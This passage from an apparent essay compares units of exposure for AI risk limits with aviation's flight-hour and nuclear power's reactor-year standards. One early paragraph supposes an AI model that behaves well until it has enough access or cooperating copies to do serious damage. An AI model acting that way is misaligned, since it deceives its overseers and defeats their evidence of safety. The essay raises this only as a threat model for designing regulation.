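The risk of model theft depends little on the number of queries. If usage grew tenfold on the same servers with the same security, the yearly risk of theft would stay the same and the risk per query would fall by 90 percent. But a more popular model may be a more attractive target. After a theft, the developer can't count the queries that the thief runs.

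Harmful action by the model itself is the hardest hazard to match to a unit of exposure. If the cause is a disposition that every copy shares, the risk depends on the number of distinct models, as it does with a hidden flaw. If agents occasionally make unrelated errors, the risk rises with agent-hours. A model might also behave well until it has enough access or enough cooperating copies to do serious damage. The chance that it acts harmfully would then increase with the scale of deployment, and years of safe operation at a smaller scale would be weak evidence of safety at a larger one.

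### Three tests for a unit of exposure

Actuaries face a similar choice when they price insurance. They multiply a base rate by the number of exposure units, such as years of insuring a car, and then adjust for other factors. Werner and Modlin's textbook *Basic Ratemaking* gives three criteria for a good unit: it should be directly proportional to expected loss, be practical to use, and take account of any unit the industry already uses.

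Three tests seem most useful for AI: whether a unit is proportional to expected loss, practical to measure, and hard to manipulate. The first two come from Werner and Modlin, who treat resistance to manipulation as part of practicality. It deserves a separate test for AI because companies would usually count their own exposure.

A unit of exposure can be proportional to risk without explaining every difference in risk. Insuring a house for two years brings twice the expected loss of insuring it for one, but a $200,000 house doesn't necessarily bring twice the expected loss of a $100,000 house. Home insurers therefore usually charge per house-year and adjust the price for the amount of cover. An AI regulator could similarly set a limit per deployment and make it stricter for more capable models.

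A proportional unit should also change when exposure changes. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) treats payroll as a better unit than the number of employees for workers' compensation insurance, because the benefits depend on wages. The number of AI users has the same weakness, since it doesn't change when each user sends more queries.

The unit most proportional to risk may be impossible to count. For insurance against defective products, Werner and Modlin say the best unit in theory would be the number of products in use. Manufacturers seldom know that number, so insurers use gross sales. Sales reflect use well for a cup of coffee, which the customer finishes quickly, but less well for a lawnmower that may run for years. A developer can count queries to its own servers as they happen. A model that anyone can download is more like the lawnmower, because people may keep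 using it where the developer can't count their queries. Misuse attempts are also hard to count, because successful attackers may look like ordinary users.

Werner and Modlin use car insurance to show how a unit of exposure can be manipulated. Miles driven might predict accidents better than car-years, but drivers who report their own mileage can lie about it. Devices that record mileage automatically are making miles a more practical unit. AI companies already record queries and compute automatically, though an outsider would need some way to check those records.

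Drivers who pay for insurance by the mile have an incentive to report fewer miles, but a developer under a limit on risk per query has an incentive to report more queries, because each one raises the total risk it may impose. The developer could lower its risk per query by splitting tasks into more queries or running harmless automated ones. A limit on risk per calendar year avoids this problem because the developer can't increase the number of years.

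Werner and Modlin's remaining criterion, historical precedence, matters little while AI has no established unit, but it could become very important once regulators choose one. In the 1980s, American insurers came under pressure to replace payroll with hours worked as the unit for the medical part of workers' compensation, because payroll seemed unfair to unionised companies with higher wages. They kept payroll, partly because they feared the transition, and adjusted their pricing formulas instead. A new unit can change individual premiums sharply and make years of earlier data hard to use. AI developers could avoid some of this difficulty by recording their activity in several units from the start.

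## The flight hour in aviation

The flight hour does fairly well on all three tests. More flying generally means more risk, airlines record their hours anyway, and flying empty airplanes to improve a safety figure would be far too expensive. But the limit usually attached to this unit, one catastrophe in a billion flight hours, applies only to a single failure condition. A failure condition is one particular way for an airplane's equipment to fail, together with the effects, such as losing every cockpit display while flying in cloud. An airliner may have a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and each has its own allowance of one in a billion.

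The current American limits are in the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can comply with the agency's rule on airplane systems. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The average probability of such a condition must be on the order of 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour or lower. The limit is 10<sup>-7</sup> for hazardous conditions, which may seriously or fatally injure a small number of people, and 10<sup>-5</sup> for major ones, which may cause minor injuries or greatly increase the crew's workload.

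### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

The number goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators put the chance of a severe accident from any cause at about one in a million flight hours. They estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10 percent of those accidents, so they wanted all such hazards together to cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved onerous. The regulators therefore assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

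10<sup>-6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the number ever since.

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four per 10 million hours, and regulators set the objective at one per 10 million hours because they wanted safety to improve. On this account, meeting the limit required a fourfold improvement in the risk from aircraft systems, whereas the FAA's account implies that the limit held that risk roughly constant.

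Both accounts depend on the same two round guesses, 10 percent and 100 conditions. The second guess still matters because a manufacturer that checks each condition against its own limit doesn't have to show the total risk. An airplane with 300 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, would carry three times the intended risk. In principle, describing one condition as two would double its allowance.

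Neither account mentions fleet size, which Rushby (2009) uses to explain the number in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. In his example, a manufacturer builds 100 airplanes of a type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10<sup>7</sup> hours. If the type has ten subsystems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, and none of the 100 failures is expected during the fleet's life, each can have a probability of about 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. That rate is slightly too high for that condition, because it makes the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life one. The chance of at least one is 63 percent, although any particular failure has only a 1 percent chance of occurring.

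The same figures appear in Lloyd and Tye's 1982 book *Systematic Safety*. Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers. Lloyd and Tye took 10<sup>-9</sup> as given and calculated that a fleet of 100 aircraft might have one catastrophe of some kind in about 30 years, which they considered close to "virtually never". They therefore seem to have used the fleet to check the number, not to derive it.

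### A limit sized for 100 airplanes

The FAA also defines an "extremely improbable" failure in words, as one that nobody anticipates during the entire operational life of all airplanes of a type. A larger fleet needs a lower failure rate per flight hour to meet this definition, because more airplanes give a rare failure more chances to happen. The hourly number doesn't change with fleet size, so it matches the verbal definition only for a fleet of a certain size.

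Some modern fleets are more than 100 times larger than Lloyd and Tye's. Airbus has delivered 12,497 airplanes in its A320 family, and Ladkin reports 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. The table applies the 1982 assumption of 3,000 hours a year for 33 years to both. That assumption is still reasonable. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 78.3 million flight hours in 2025 for 30,660 jets, or about 2,550 hours each, even counting parked jets.

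| Fleet | Airplanes | Lifetime flight hours | Chance that one failure condition at the limit ever occurs | Expected catastrophes from 100 conditions at the limit | Hourly limit that would match the 1982 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd and Tye's example | 100 | 10 million | 1% | 1 | 10<sup>-9</sup> |
| Boeing 787 | 1,115 | 110 million | 10% | 11 | 9 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
| Airbus A320 family | 12,497 | 1.2 billion | 71% | 124 | 8 × 10<sup>-12</sup> |

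In the A320 family, a failure condition exactly at the limit would more likely than not occur at some point, so it would meet the number for "extremely improbable" but not the definition. The family includes several generations with different equipment, so some failure conditions affect only part of the fleet. But at 3,000 hours a year, even the 4,387 A320neos delivered so far, the newest generation, would fly 13 million hours annually, which is more than Lloyd and Tye's fleet would fly in its whole life.

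Koopman (2024), writing in the same exchange as Ladkin, calls 10<sup>-9</sup> a legacy number. Koopman thinks it could easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is that no airplane of a type ever has such a failure. Modern airplanes may also have more equipment that can fail catastrophically, which would undermine the assumption of 100 conditions. But Koopman says tightening the number has diminishing value, because at some point failures that designers didn't foresee are likely to dominate.

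The FAA wants a condition to be so unlikely that nobody anticipates it on any transport airplane covered by the standard, whatever its type. But it assesses one application at a time, so it asks each manufacturer only about its own type. Separate limits for each AI company would leave the same gap, because none would cover the combined risk from all companies.

So far the generous limit has done little visible harm. If the systems of every jet failed catastrophically at the full permitted rate of 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour, equipment failures alone would cause about eight catastrophes a year at 2025's level of flying. Boeing counted 31 fatal accidents from all causes from 2016 to 2025, or about three a year. The FAA states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", and it has left them unchanged because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable.

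Part of the explanation is that manufacturers have to do more than meet the number. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, so designers have to provide backups or other protection. A calculated probability below 10<sup>-9</sup> is also insufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA doesn't rely on the one-in-a-billion limit by itself, so an AI regulator that adopted only that limit would leave out these other requirements.

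### Calculating an average probability per flight hour

Engineers calculate an "average probability per flight hour" from whole flights, although the term sounds like a failure rate. They first estimate the length and profile of an average flight for the airplane type. Then they work out the probability that the failure condition occurs on a given flight and average it over all the flights in a relevant period, such as the airplane's life. Finally, they divide the result by the average flight's duration in hours.

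The averaging matters most when a failure can stay hidden. Suppose an airplane makes two-hour flights and depends on a pump that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in each hour. Its backup has a 1 in a million chance of failing per hour, but nobody would notice a failure until mechanics tested the backup, which they do every 500 flights. On the first flight after a test, the chance of losing both pumps is about 4 × 10<sup>-11</sup>. By the 500th flight, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has failed, and the chance of losing both has risen to 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup>.

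The average over the 500 flights is about 10<sup>-8</sup> per flight. Dividing by two hours gives 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour, five times the limit for a catastrophic failure. If the mechanics test the backup every 100 flights instead, the rate falls to 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour and the same pumps meet the limit.

An average can also hide the most dangerous flights. In the example, the last flight before a test is 500 times as risky as the first flight after it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanied the new guidance, added requirements for catastrophes that result from two failures when one could go unnoticed for more than one flight. Under the guidance, the hidden failure should have a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the chance of the remaining failure should be on the order of 10<sup>-5</sup> per flight hour or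 less. The FAA thus sets a kind of two-part limit, on the average risk and on the risk of an individual flight.

AI safeguards can fail silently too. If a filter against dangerous queries stopped working for a week, most of the year's risk could fall in that week, yet the developer's average risk per query over the year might still look acceptable.

### Hazards that come with every take-off

Dividing by flight time gives odd results when the danger doesn't depend on flight time. *Normalized Average Probability*, an essay on the technical website MathPages, considers a system that can fail catastrophically only in the first half hour of a flight. During that half hour its failure rate is 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, so the risk is 10<sup>-8</sup> per flight, however long the flight lasts. The table compares the same system on two types of airplane. The last two columns show the official score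 under the method European regulators use and under the FAA's 2024 guidance.

| Average flight | Risk per flight | Flights in 10 million hours | Expected catastrophes in 10 million hours | European score per flight hour | FAA score per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10<sup>-8</sup> | 1 million | 0.01 | 10<sup>-9</sup> | 10<sup>-8</sup> |
| 2 hours | 10<sup>-8</sup> | 5 million | 0.05 | 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup> | 10<sup>-8</sup> |

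Under the European method, the system passes on the long-haul airplane and fails on the short-haul one. The equipment is identical, but the short-haul airplane takes off five times as often per hour flown. Manufacturers estimate the average flight length in advance from their own expectations and from experience with similar types. If an airline later moved a long-haul airplane to shorter routes, its risk per flight hour would rise even though its equipment had not changed.

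If a failure matters only during one phase of flight, the FAA instead has manufacturers divide the risk per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's actual length, so that they don't average the risk over the rest of the flight. This works as a limit per flight, although the FAA expresses it per flight hour. Under this rule, the system's risk is 10<sup>-8</sup> per flight hour on both airplanes, which is ten times the limit.

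MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the FAA has misunderstood why engineers divide by flight time. On this view, the basic measure of transport safety is deaths per passenger-mile. Large jets cruise at about the same speed, so flight hours can stand in for miles, and the number of passengers cancels out. The long-haul airplane's better score is justified because it carries people about five times as far for each risky take-off. The essay also criticises the FAA's formula for hidden failures, which omits the sum over flights that the accompanying text still specifies.

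MathPages is right about passenger-miles, but other units matter too. Risk per mile is useful to someone choosing how to cross an ocean, but a person living beside the runway is exposed to take-offs and gains nothing from the hours of safe cruising that follow. The agent-hour could have the same problem if an AI agent were most dangerous when it first gained access to a system. Longer tasks would then lower the risk per hour without making any task safer.

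### Why accident statistics count departures

Designers work to a limit per flight hour, but the industry usually reports accidents per flight. Boeing and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) both give rates per million departures. *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025* (Goytia, 2026) gives ICAO's rate for 2025 as 2.2. Boeing's reason, quoted in Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type*, is that accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours.

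Boeing's list of accidents in 2025 fits that explanation. Only 6 of the 36 happened in cruise, and none of those destroyed the airplane. Another 16 happened on landing, 8 while the airplane was parked, and the rest during taxiing, take-off or approach. A ten-hour flight normally has one take-off and one landing, the same as a one-hour flight, so most of these dangers grow with the number of flights.

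Vincent still prefers hours, arguing that time exposed to a risk relates best to people's lives. A 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours, which makes a rate of one fatal accident per million hours easier to picture. This is a reason to explain risk in hours, but it doesn't show that hours predict accidents well.

The choice of unit also affects trends in the accident rate. Boeing's totals give an average flight time of just under two hours since 1959 and almost 2.4 hours in 2025. If the risk per flight were the same in 2025 as over the whole period, the longer flights alone would make the 2025 accident rate per hour 17 percent lower than the rate for the whole period.

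Even counts of departures vary by source. For 2025, Boeing counted 33.1 million departures, Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counted 35.2 million flights, and Goytia gives 38 million. The totals differ at least partly because they cover different aircraft and operations. Airbus, for instance, includes only Western-built jets with more than 40 passengers and leaves out training and test flights.

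Definitions of an accident can matter more. Boeing and Airbus both left the June 2025 crash of an Air India 787, which killed 260 people, out of their statistics because its cause was still undetermined. The three fatal accidents they did count killed 83, so the exclusion removed about three quarters of the deaths. Airbus warns that a single year may not reflect the long-term trend and relies mainly on ten-year averages.

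Airbus also excludes sabotage, terrorism, military action and suicide. This makes sense for a company measuring how safely airplanes operate, but a similar exclusion for AI would remove most misuse. Aviation's accident rates are therefore a better model for hidden flaws and agents' mistakes than for deliberate attacks.

### Slow growth and a gradual start

Rates are a reasonable way to manage aviation risk partly because aviation grows slowly. Boeing reports that departures rose by 22 percent between the decade from 2006 to 2015 and the decade from 2016 to 2025, while the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent. The number of fatal accidents therefore fell by about half. The invented developer also cut its risk per query by 60 percent, but its total risk still quadrupled.

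Airbus expects passenger traffic to grow by about 3.6 percent a year in the long term. At that pace, traffic doubles in about 20 years, so the accident rate has to halve over the same period to keep the number of accidents constant. Customers' direct use of Google's models grew proportionally more in one year than passenger traffic would in 40 years at that pace.

Slow growth also helps with a lack of evidence, because nobody can test an airplane's software for long enough to show that it fails only once in a billion hours. Rushby thinks random testing under realistic conditions can feasibly measure failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli calculated that tests for a rate of 1 in a billion could take 114,000 years. Engineers once hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. If three versions each failed once in 1,000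 demands and failed independently, all three would fail together only once in a billion demands. But experiments and theory both showed that separately written programs can have related failures, so multiplying the probabilities is unsafe.

Because direct measurement is impossible, software standards concentrate on how developers write and check the code. Rushby counts 65 objectives that a widely used standard sets for software whose failure would be hazardous, and 66 that it sets for software whose failure would be catastrophic. The corresponding numerical limits differ by a factor of 100, and it isn't clear how one additional objective could make software 100 times more reliable.

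In 2014, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an explanation of why certification works anyway. A successful type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its life, but the manufacturer may have only about 1,000 test flights to learn from when the FAA approves the type, far too few to support a prediction for its whole life. They argue that regulators at first need confidence only in the next six months or so, when few airplanes are in service. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the following six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

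This account combines the method for hidden flaws with a fleet that starts small. It was a proposal, and the plan was to test it by asking certifiers whether they found it plausible and by checking whether realistic numbers would support it. Production rates do limit how fast exposure can rise. Airbus is working towards producing 75 A320-family airplanes a month, or 900 a year, which is only about 7 percent of the number it has delivered so far.

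A developer can release a new AI model to all its existing users much faster than Airbus can build airplanes, so most of the exposure may come before there is any record of safe use. The developer could reproduce some of aviation's gradual start by releasing the model to a small share of users and expanding only as queries accumulate without a failure. Each expansion would have to be modest because, as in the earlier hidden-flaw example, a year without failures is weak evidence of safety once usage grows tenfold.

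## The reactor-year in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators usually state limits per reactor-year, whereas aviation regulators count hours of use. A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year, however much electricity it produces. The best-known limit applies to core damage frequency, the estimated yearly frequency of accidents that damage a reactor's core. The American benchmark is 10<sup>-4</sup> per reactor-year, or one such accident in 10,000 reactor-years.

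Core damage is too rare for analysts to measure its frequency at a single plant, so they calculate it. They list the events that could start an accident, such as an earthquake or a loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each one happens. They then multiply each frequency by the chance that the safety systems and operators fail to keep the core cool, and add up the results to get the core damage frequency. If a reactor loses grid power once in 20 years, and its backups fail on one such occasion in 10,000, this adds 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> a year to the total.

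Benchmarks vary by country, according to an international survey summarised in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026). China and South Korea aim for 10<sup>-4</sup> at existing reactors and 10<sup>-5</sup> at new ones. The Netherlands has a limit of 10<sup>-6</sup> for both. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no number. The American figure is an objective, whereas Swiss law makes 10<sup>-4</sup> a limit for existing plants.

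### From core damage to deaths

Core damage matters mainly because it can release radiation, but it may harm nobody if the containment building around the core holds. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two objectives that address health directly. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Gordon and colleagues give the usual numerical versions as 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> a year for prompt death within a mile of the plant's boundary and 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> a year for cancer within ten miles.

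The core damage benchmark stands in for these objectives because analysts can estimate core damage frequency without modelling winds, evacuations and radiation doses. A reactor at 10<sup>-4</sup> a year meets the cancer objective if a core damage accident gives the average person nearby no more than a 2 percent chance of dying of cancer. NRC's *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Nuclear Power Plant Site Risks* puts that chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, based on a survey of accident studies. Even at the upper end, the cancer risk would be 10<sup>-7</sup> a year, a twentieth of the objective. The NRC addresses prompt deaths with a further benchmark, which is 10<sup>-5</sup> per reactor-year for large early releases of radiation.

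The capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues would derive from risk limits are similar stand-ins for those limits. The nuclear case suggests continuing to consult the original limits, because judging a plant by the core damage benchmark can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by the health objectives.

### Reactors, electricity and years at power

Gordon and colleagues explain that safety goals are per reactor largely because analysts have always studied one reactor at a time. There is also an engineering reason to count reactors, because a reactor with lower output doesn't necessarily have proportionally fewer accidents. For example, an earthquake is as likely at a small reactor as at a large one beside it.

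A limit per unit of electricity would be much stricter for small reactors. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, a limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> per year is equivalent to 10<sup>-7</sup> per megawatt-year. To meet the same limit per megawatt-year, an 80-megawatt reactor would have to achieve 8 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per year. Under a limit per reactor-year, a country that replaced the large reactor with a dozen small ones could have about twelve times as many accidents for roughly the same electricity, although each accident would probably be smaller.

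The "year" in reactor-year also needs defining. Analysts often calculate accident frequencies per reactor-critical-year, a year in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction throughout, but real reactors stop for refuelling and repairs. The reactors at the plant studied in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) run 93 percent of the time, so a frequency of 10<sup>-4</sup> per reactor-critical-year is 9.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per calendar year.

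That conversion covers only accidents that begin while the reactor is at power. Counting only causes inside the plant, the same report estimates that accidents starting at low power or during shutdown would cost an average of $72,000 a year per reactor, compared with $80,000 per year at power, or about $74,000 per calendar year, for accidents starting at power. Roughly half the expected economic damage from these causes therefore comes from periods when the reactor is producing little or no electricity. For radiation dose, the share is a little over a quarter. A unit that counted only productive time would miss these accidents, much as a per-query limit would miss the theft of a model that nobody was querying.

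### Weinberg's argument about a larger fleet

If every reactor were exactly at the benchmark of 10<sup>-4</sup> per reactor-year, a fleet of 440, roughly the size of the world's in recent decades, would have one core damage accident every 23 years on average. With ten times as many reactors, the average interval would be a little over two years, with every reactor still meeting the benchmark. Regulators assess their own countries' reactors one by one, so the benchmark does not limit the worldwide total. At 10<sup>-4</sup>, a country with two reactors would average one accident every 5,000 years, and a country with 90 would average one about every 110 years.

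In *The future of nuclear energy*, the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1981) argued that a major commitment to nuclear power was possible only if the probability of a plant-disabling accident fell further and the public accepted relatively remote risks to health. About 500 large reactors were in service or planned at the time. At 10<sup>-4</sup> per reactor-year, 500 reactors would have one such accident every 20 years on average.

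Three years later, Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues (1984) found in *The Second Nuclear Era* that every commercially available type of reactor already met the NRC's proposed goal. Changes after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had made a core melt three to six times less likely at the average light-water reactor, the most common American type. That improvement would offset a threefold to sixfold increase in the number of reactors. Weinberg and colleagues therefore thought that, with improved versions of existing designs, the world's fleet could grow several times over and still put people in very little danger.

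Weinberg and colleagues nevertheless recommended developing an "inherently safe" reactor for widespread deployment, with a prototype that would cost about $500 million. Their leading candidate was a Swedish design with no known sequence of failures that would melt the core. Conventional reactors had become safer by becoming more complicated and expensive, and the group thought a simpler kind of safety could make nuclear power much more acceptable.

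Their case depended more on public confidence than on expected deaths. In their account, Three Mile Island "all but ended" the first nuclear era in the United States, where 58 reactors were cancelled between 1978 and 1983. If people react to each accident rather than to the rate per reactor-year, an industry that grows tenfold needs reactors about ten times safer to keep the same public support. This is an argument for tracking the total frequency of accidents even when the risk to each person is tiny.

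The stricter benchmark that some countries set for new reactors partly does what Weinberg wanted. Adding 4,400 reactors at 10<sup>-5</sup> per year to 440 at 10<sup>-4</sup> would double the expected number of accidents while multiplying the fleet by eleven. But reactors are also staying in service longer, a trend Weinberg described in *New Life for Nuclear Power*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. At 10<sup>-4</sup> per year, a reactor has a 0.4 percent chance of core damage over 40 years and a 0.8 percent chance over 80. A limit per reactor would have to count the extra decades, which a limit per reactor-year permits.

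### One reactor or the whole site

Nearly 80 percent of nuclear sites worldwide have more than one reactor, according to an estimate by an International Atomic Energy Agency official reported in Nuclear Engineering International. If someone lived beside three reactors that were each exactly at the cancer objective, that person's risk would be three times the objective.

The NRC's 1986 policy used both "plant" and "site", so it didn't settle whether its health objectives applied to each reactor or to the whole site. In 2004 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, concluded that they apply to the whole site, so the combined risk from all its reactors should stay within them. The committee couldn't agree on what to do about core damage frequency. In 2005 NRC staff acknowledged that people near a site are exposed to everything on it, but defended their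 practice of assessing each reactor separately, arguing that no American site had more than three reactors and the risks were low.

In *On The Issue of Integrated Risk*, Fleming, a consultant who specialises in these risk calculations, sides with the committee on the health objectives. Fleming finds the staff's argument reasonable but unconvincing, partly because the studies behind it considered only accidents at one reactor at a time. Those studies couldn't show that accidents involving several reactors were rare enough to ignore.

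The NRC did not put the committee's view into practice. In scoping estimates made after the 2011 Fukushima accident, it stated that the objectives apply to each reactor and that no safety goal covers a whole site. Hudson and Modarres (2017) note that NRC policy left accidents involving multiple reactors out of safety goal evaluations, even though nearly 60 percent of American sites had more than one reactor. According to Gordon and colleagues, Britain calculates the risk of death to people off-site for the whole site, while South Korea calculates it for each reactor.

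### Eight small reactors in place of one

Plans for modular plants made the question more pressing, because a modular plant may use four to eight small reactors to match the output of a single large reactor. Fleming describes three options that NRC staff considered.

The first option was to leave the practice unchanged. Each of eight modules could then have a core damage frequency of 10<sup>-4</sup> per year, and the whole plant 8 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, or one accident in 1,250 years. Under the second option, the modules would share the existing goal, so each would have to achieve 1.25 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per year. This second option does not account for a small core containing less radioactive material than a large one.

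The staff preferred a third option, which would judge the modules together. The NRC would ignore the modules' power when assessing how well the plant prevented accidents, but would consider it when assessing how well the plant limited their consequences. Fleming found it unclear how this would work in practice.

The choice between the options depends on what the limit is meant to control. Suppose an accident at one module releases an eighth as much radiation as an accident at the large reactor. Keeping the goal at 10<sup>-4</sup> per module would then leave the expected release unchanged but allow eight times as many accidents. Dividing the goal by eight would keep the expected number of accidents the same and cut the expected release to an eighth. A regulator concerned only with expected harm might accept the first option, but Weinberg was worried about the expected number of accidents.

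Both calculations assume that accidents affect one module at a time. An earthquake that damaged all eight could release as much radiation as an accident at the large reactor. Shared equipment and staff add to this concern. Nuclear Engineering International describes proposed sites where operators would run six or twelve small reactors from one control room. It also reports disagreement over whether a reactor counts as a "unit" or only as a "module" within one. Under a per-unit limit, the number of allowances a plant receives would depend on that definition.

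Modular plants are now close to construction in the United States. The NRC staff's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026), completed in October, recommends that the Commission make the findings needed to issue a permit. The Texas plant would have four gas-cooled reactors with a combined output of 320 megawatts, about a third that of one large conventional reactor.

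### When several reactors fail together

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. OECD NEA's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* draws the lesson that reactors and fuel stores on one site can affect each other, and that simultaneous accidents can overstretch the site's shared equipment and staff. Analysts had already studied the problem in a 1983 assessment of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which Fleming describes. It covered two planned reactors, the second of which was never finished.

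After Fukushima, the NRC began its Level 3 project, a study of every major source of radiation at one American site. Level 1 of such a study estimates core damage, Level 2 the release of radiation, and Level 3 the harm to people and the economy. The site has two nearly identical reactors, two connected spent fuel pools, and spent fuel in dry casks.

The project needed measures that the reactor-year doesn't provide. One is the frequency of core damage at both reactors at once. Another is the site core damage frequency, which counts accidents at either reactor or both. Adding the two reactors' separate frequencies would count the shared accidents twice, so the analysts subtract them once:

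site frequency = reactor 1 + reactor 2 − both together

Fleming recommends stating such results per site-year, because an accident that damages two cores can't be assigned to a single reactor's year. The table compares the Seabrook estimates with those in Cooper and Kuritzky's (2026) *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*. Cooper and Kuritzky's estimates are per year at power.

| Yearly frequency of core damage | Seabrook, as planned in 1983 | NRC's study site, as of 2012 |
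|---|---|---|
| At one given reactor | 2.3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| At both reactors together | 3.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| At both in the same year, if they were independent | 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> |
| At one reactor or both | 4.3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| Earthquakes' share of accidents at both | 88% | 53% |

At both sites, accidents that damage both reactors are hundreds of times more likely than if the reactors failed independently. Yet the Seabrook reactors shared little equipment, and the NRC's analysts judged the two reactors they studied to be mostly independent. The accidents are linked largely because the same earthquake shakes both reactors. In the strongest earthquakes the NRC considered, damage to one core always meant damage to both, but after a loss of grid power, no more than about 5 percent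 of core damage accidents involved both reactors.

These are rough estimates, and Fleming says to take the Seabrook numbers "with a grain of salt". The NRC's analysts assumed that an earthquake would affect similar parts of the two reactors identically, which probably overstates the joint risk. Their figures also predate portable emergency equipment and better pump seals, which have reduced the risk.

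The reactor-year approximates the frequency of accidents well at a two-reactor site. Doubling the NRC's figure for one reactor overstates the site frequency by only about 5 percent. But it doesn't show that roughly one in eighteen of the site's core damage accidents would involve both reactors.

### Whether two releases do twice the harm

Whether an accident at two reactors does more or less than twice the harm of an accident at one depends on the kind of harm. In the NRC's scoping estimates, informal staff calculations suggest that health risk is "subadditive", meaning less than double. Fleming reports the opposite for prompt deaths. Radiation kills quickly only above a certain dose, and doubling the release can push many people over it. For one type of severe release at Seabrook, damage to both reactors made at least one prompt death about five times as likely as damage to one did. Cancer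 deaths roughly doubled, because the model set no safe dose.

The two findings may not conflict. The scoping estimates focus on cancer because a newer NRC study had found the risk of prompt death to be close to zero in the accidents it examined. Harm may therefore grow less than proportionally in most accidents and much faster in the few large enough to kill people quickly.

To estimate the cancer risk from whole sites, the NRC staff assumed that harm is proportional to the number of damaged reactors, which they considered pessimistic. They then calculated a ceiling for a site with n identical reactors:

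site risk < n × C + n<sup>2</sup> × S

Here C is one reactor's risk from events that strike the whole site, such as earthquakes, and S is its risk from events that begin at a single reactor, such as a fire. The second term has n<sup>2</sup> because any of the n reactors could start the accident, which might at worst spread to all n. The factor is 4 for two reactors and would be 144 for twelve modules. A real site should fall well below the ceiling, but the formula shows how important it is to keep an accident at one module from spreading.

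Every American site with more than one reactor had an estimated cancer risk below 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> a year, the objective for a single reactor. The margin was narrow for one two-reactor site, where the staff's inputs gave an upper estimate of at least 1.7 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, although those inputs included high allowances for fires and floods and the most pessimistic cancer risk from the earlier studies.

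The Level 3 project found a much larger margin. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues estimate that one reactor operating at power poses a cancer risk of 6.4 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per year to people within ten miles, about a thirtieth of the objective. The same reactor slightly exceeds the benchmark for core damage, so whether it looks too dangerous or very safe depends on which measure is used.

The project also examined an earthquake severe enough to cause releases from both reactors and the fuel pools in the same accident. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, find that the risk from this event is far below that from a single reactor because the event is so rare. They calculated one scenario as a proof of concept and did not add up the total risk of the site. Even two reactors were difficult to analyze with the available methods, and according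 to the 2025 report, the analysis becomes complicated very quickly with more than two.

### Letting the applicant propose the measure

Core damage frequency is a poor measure of risk for reactors that can't melt down in the usual way. Weinberg's favoured design would have scored close to zero, whatever its other dangers. The NRC's newest rules, Part 53, therefore rely on broader measures. They took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, and developers may choose them instead of the older rules.

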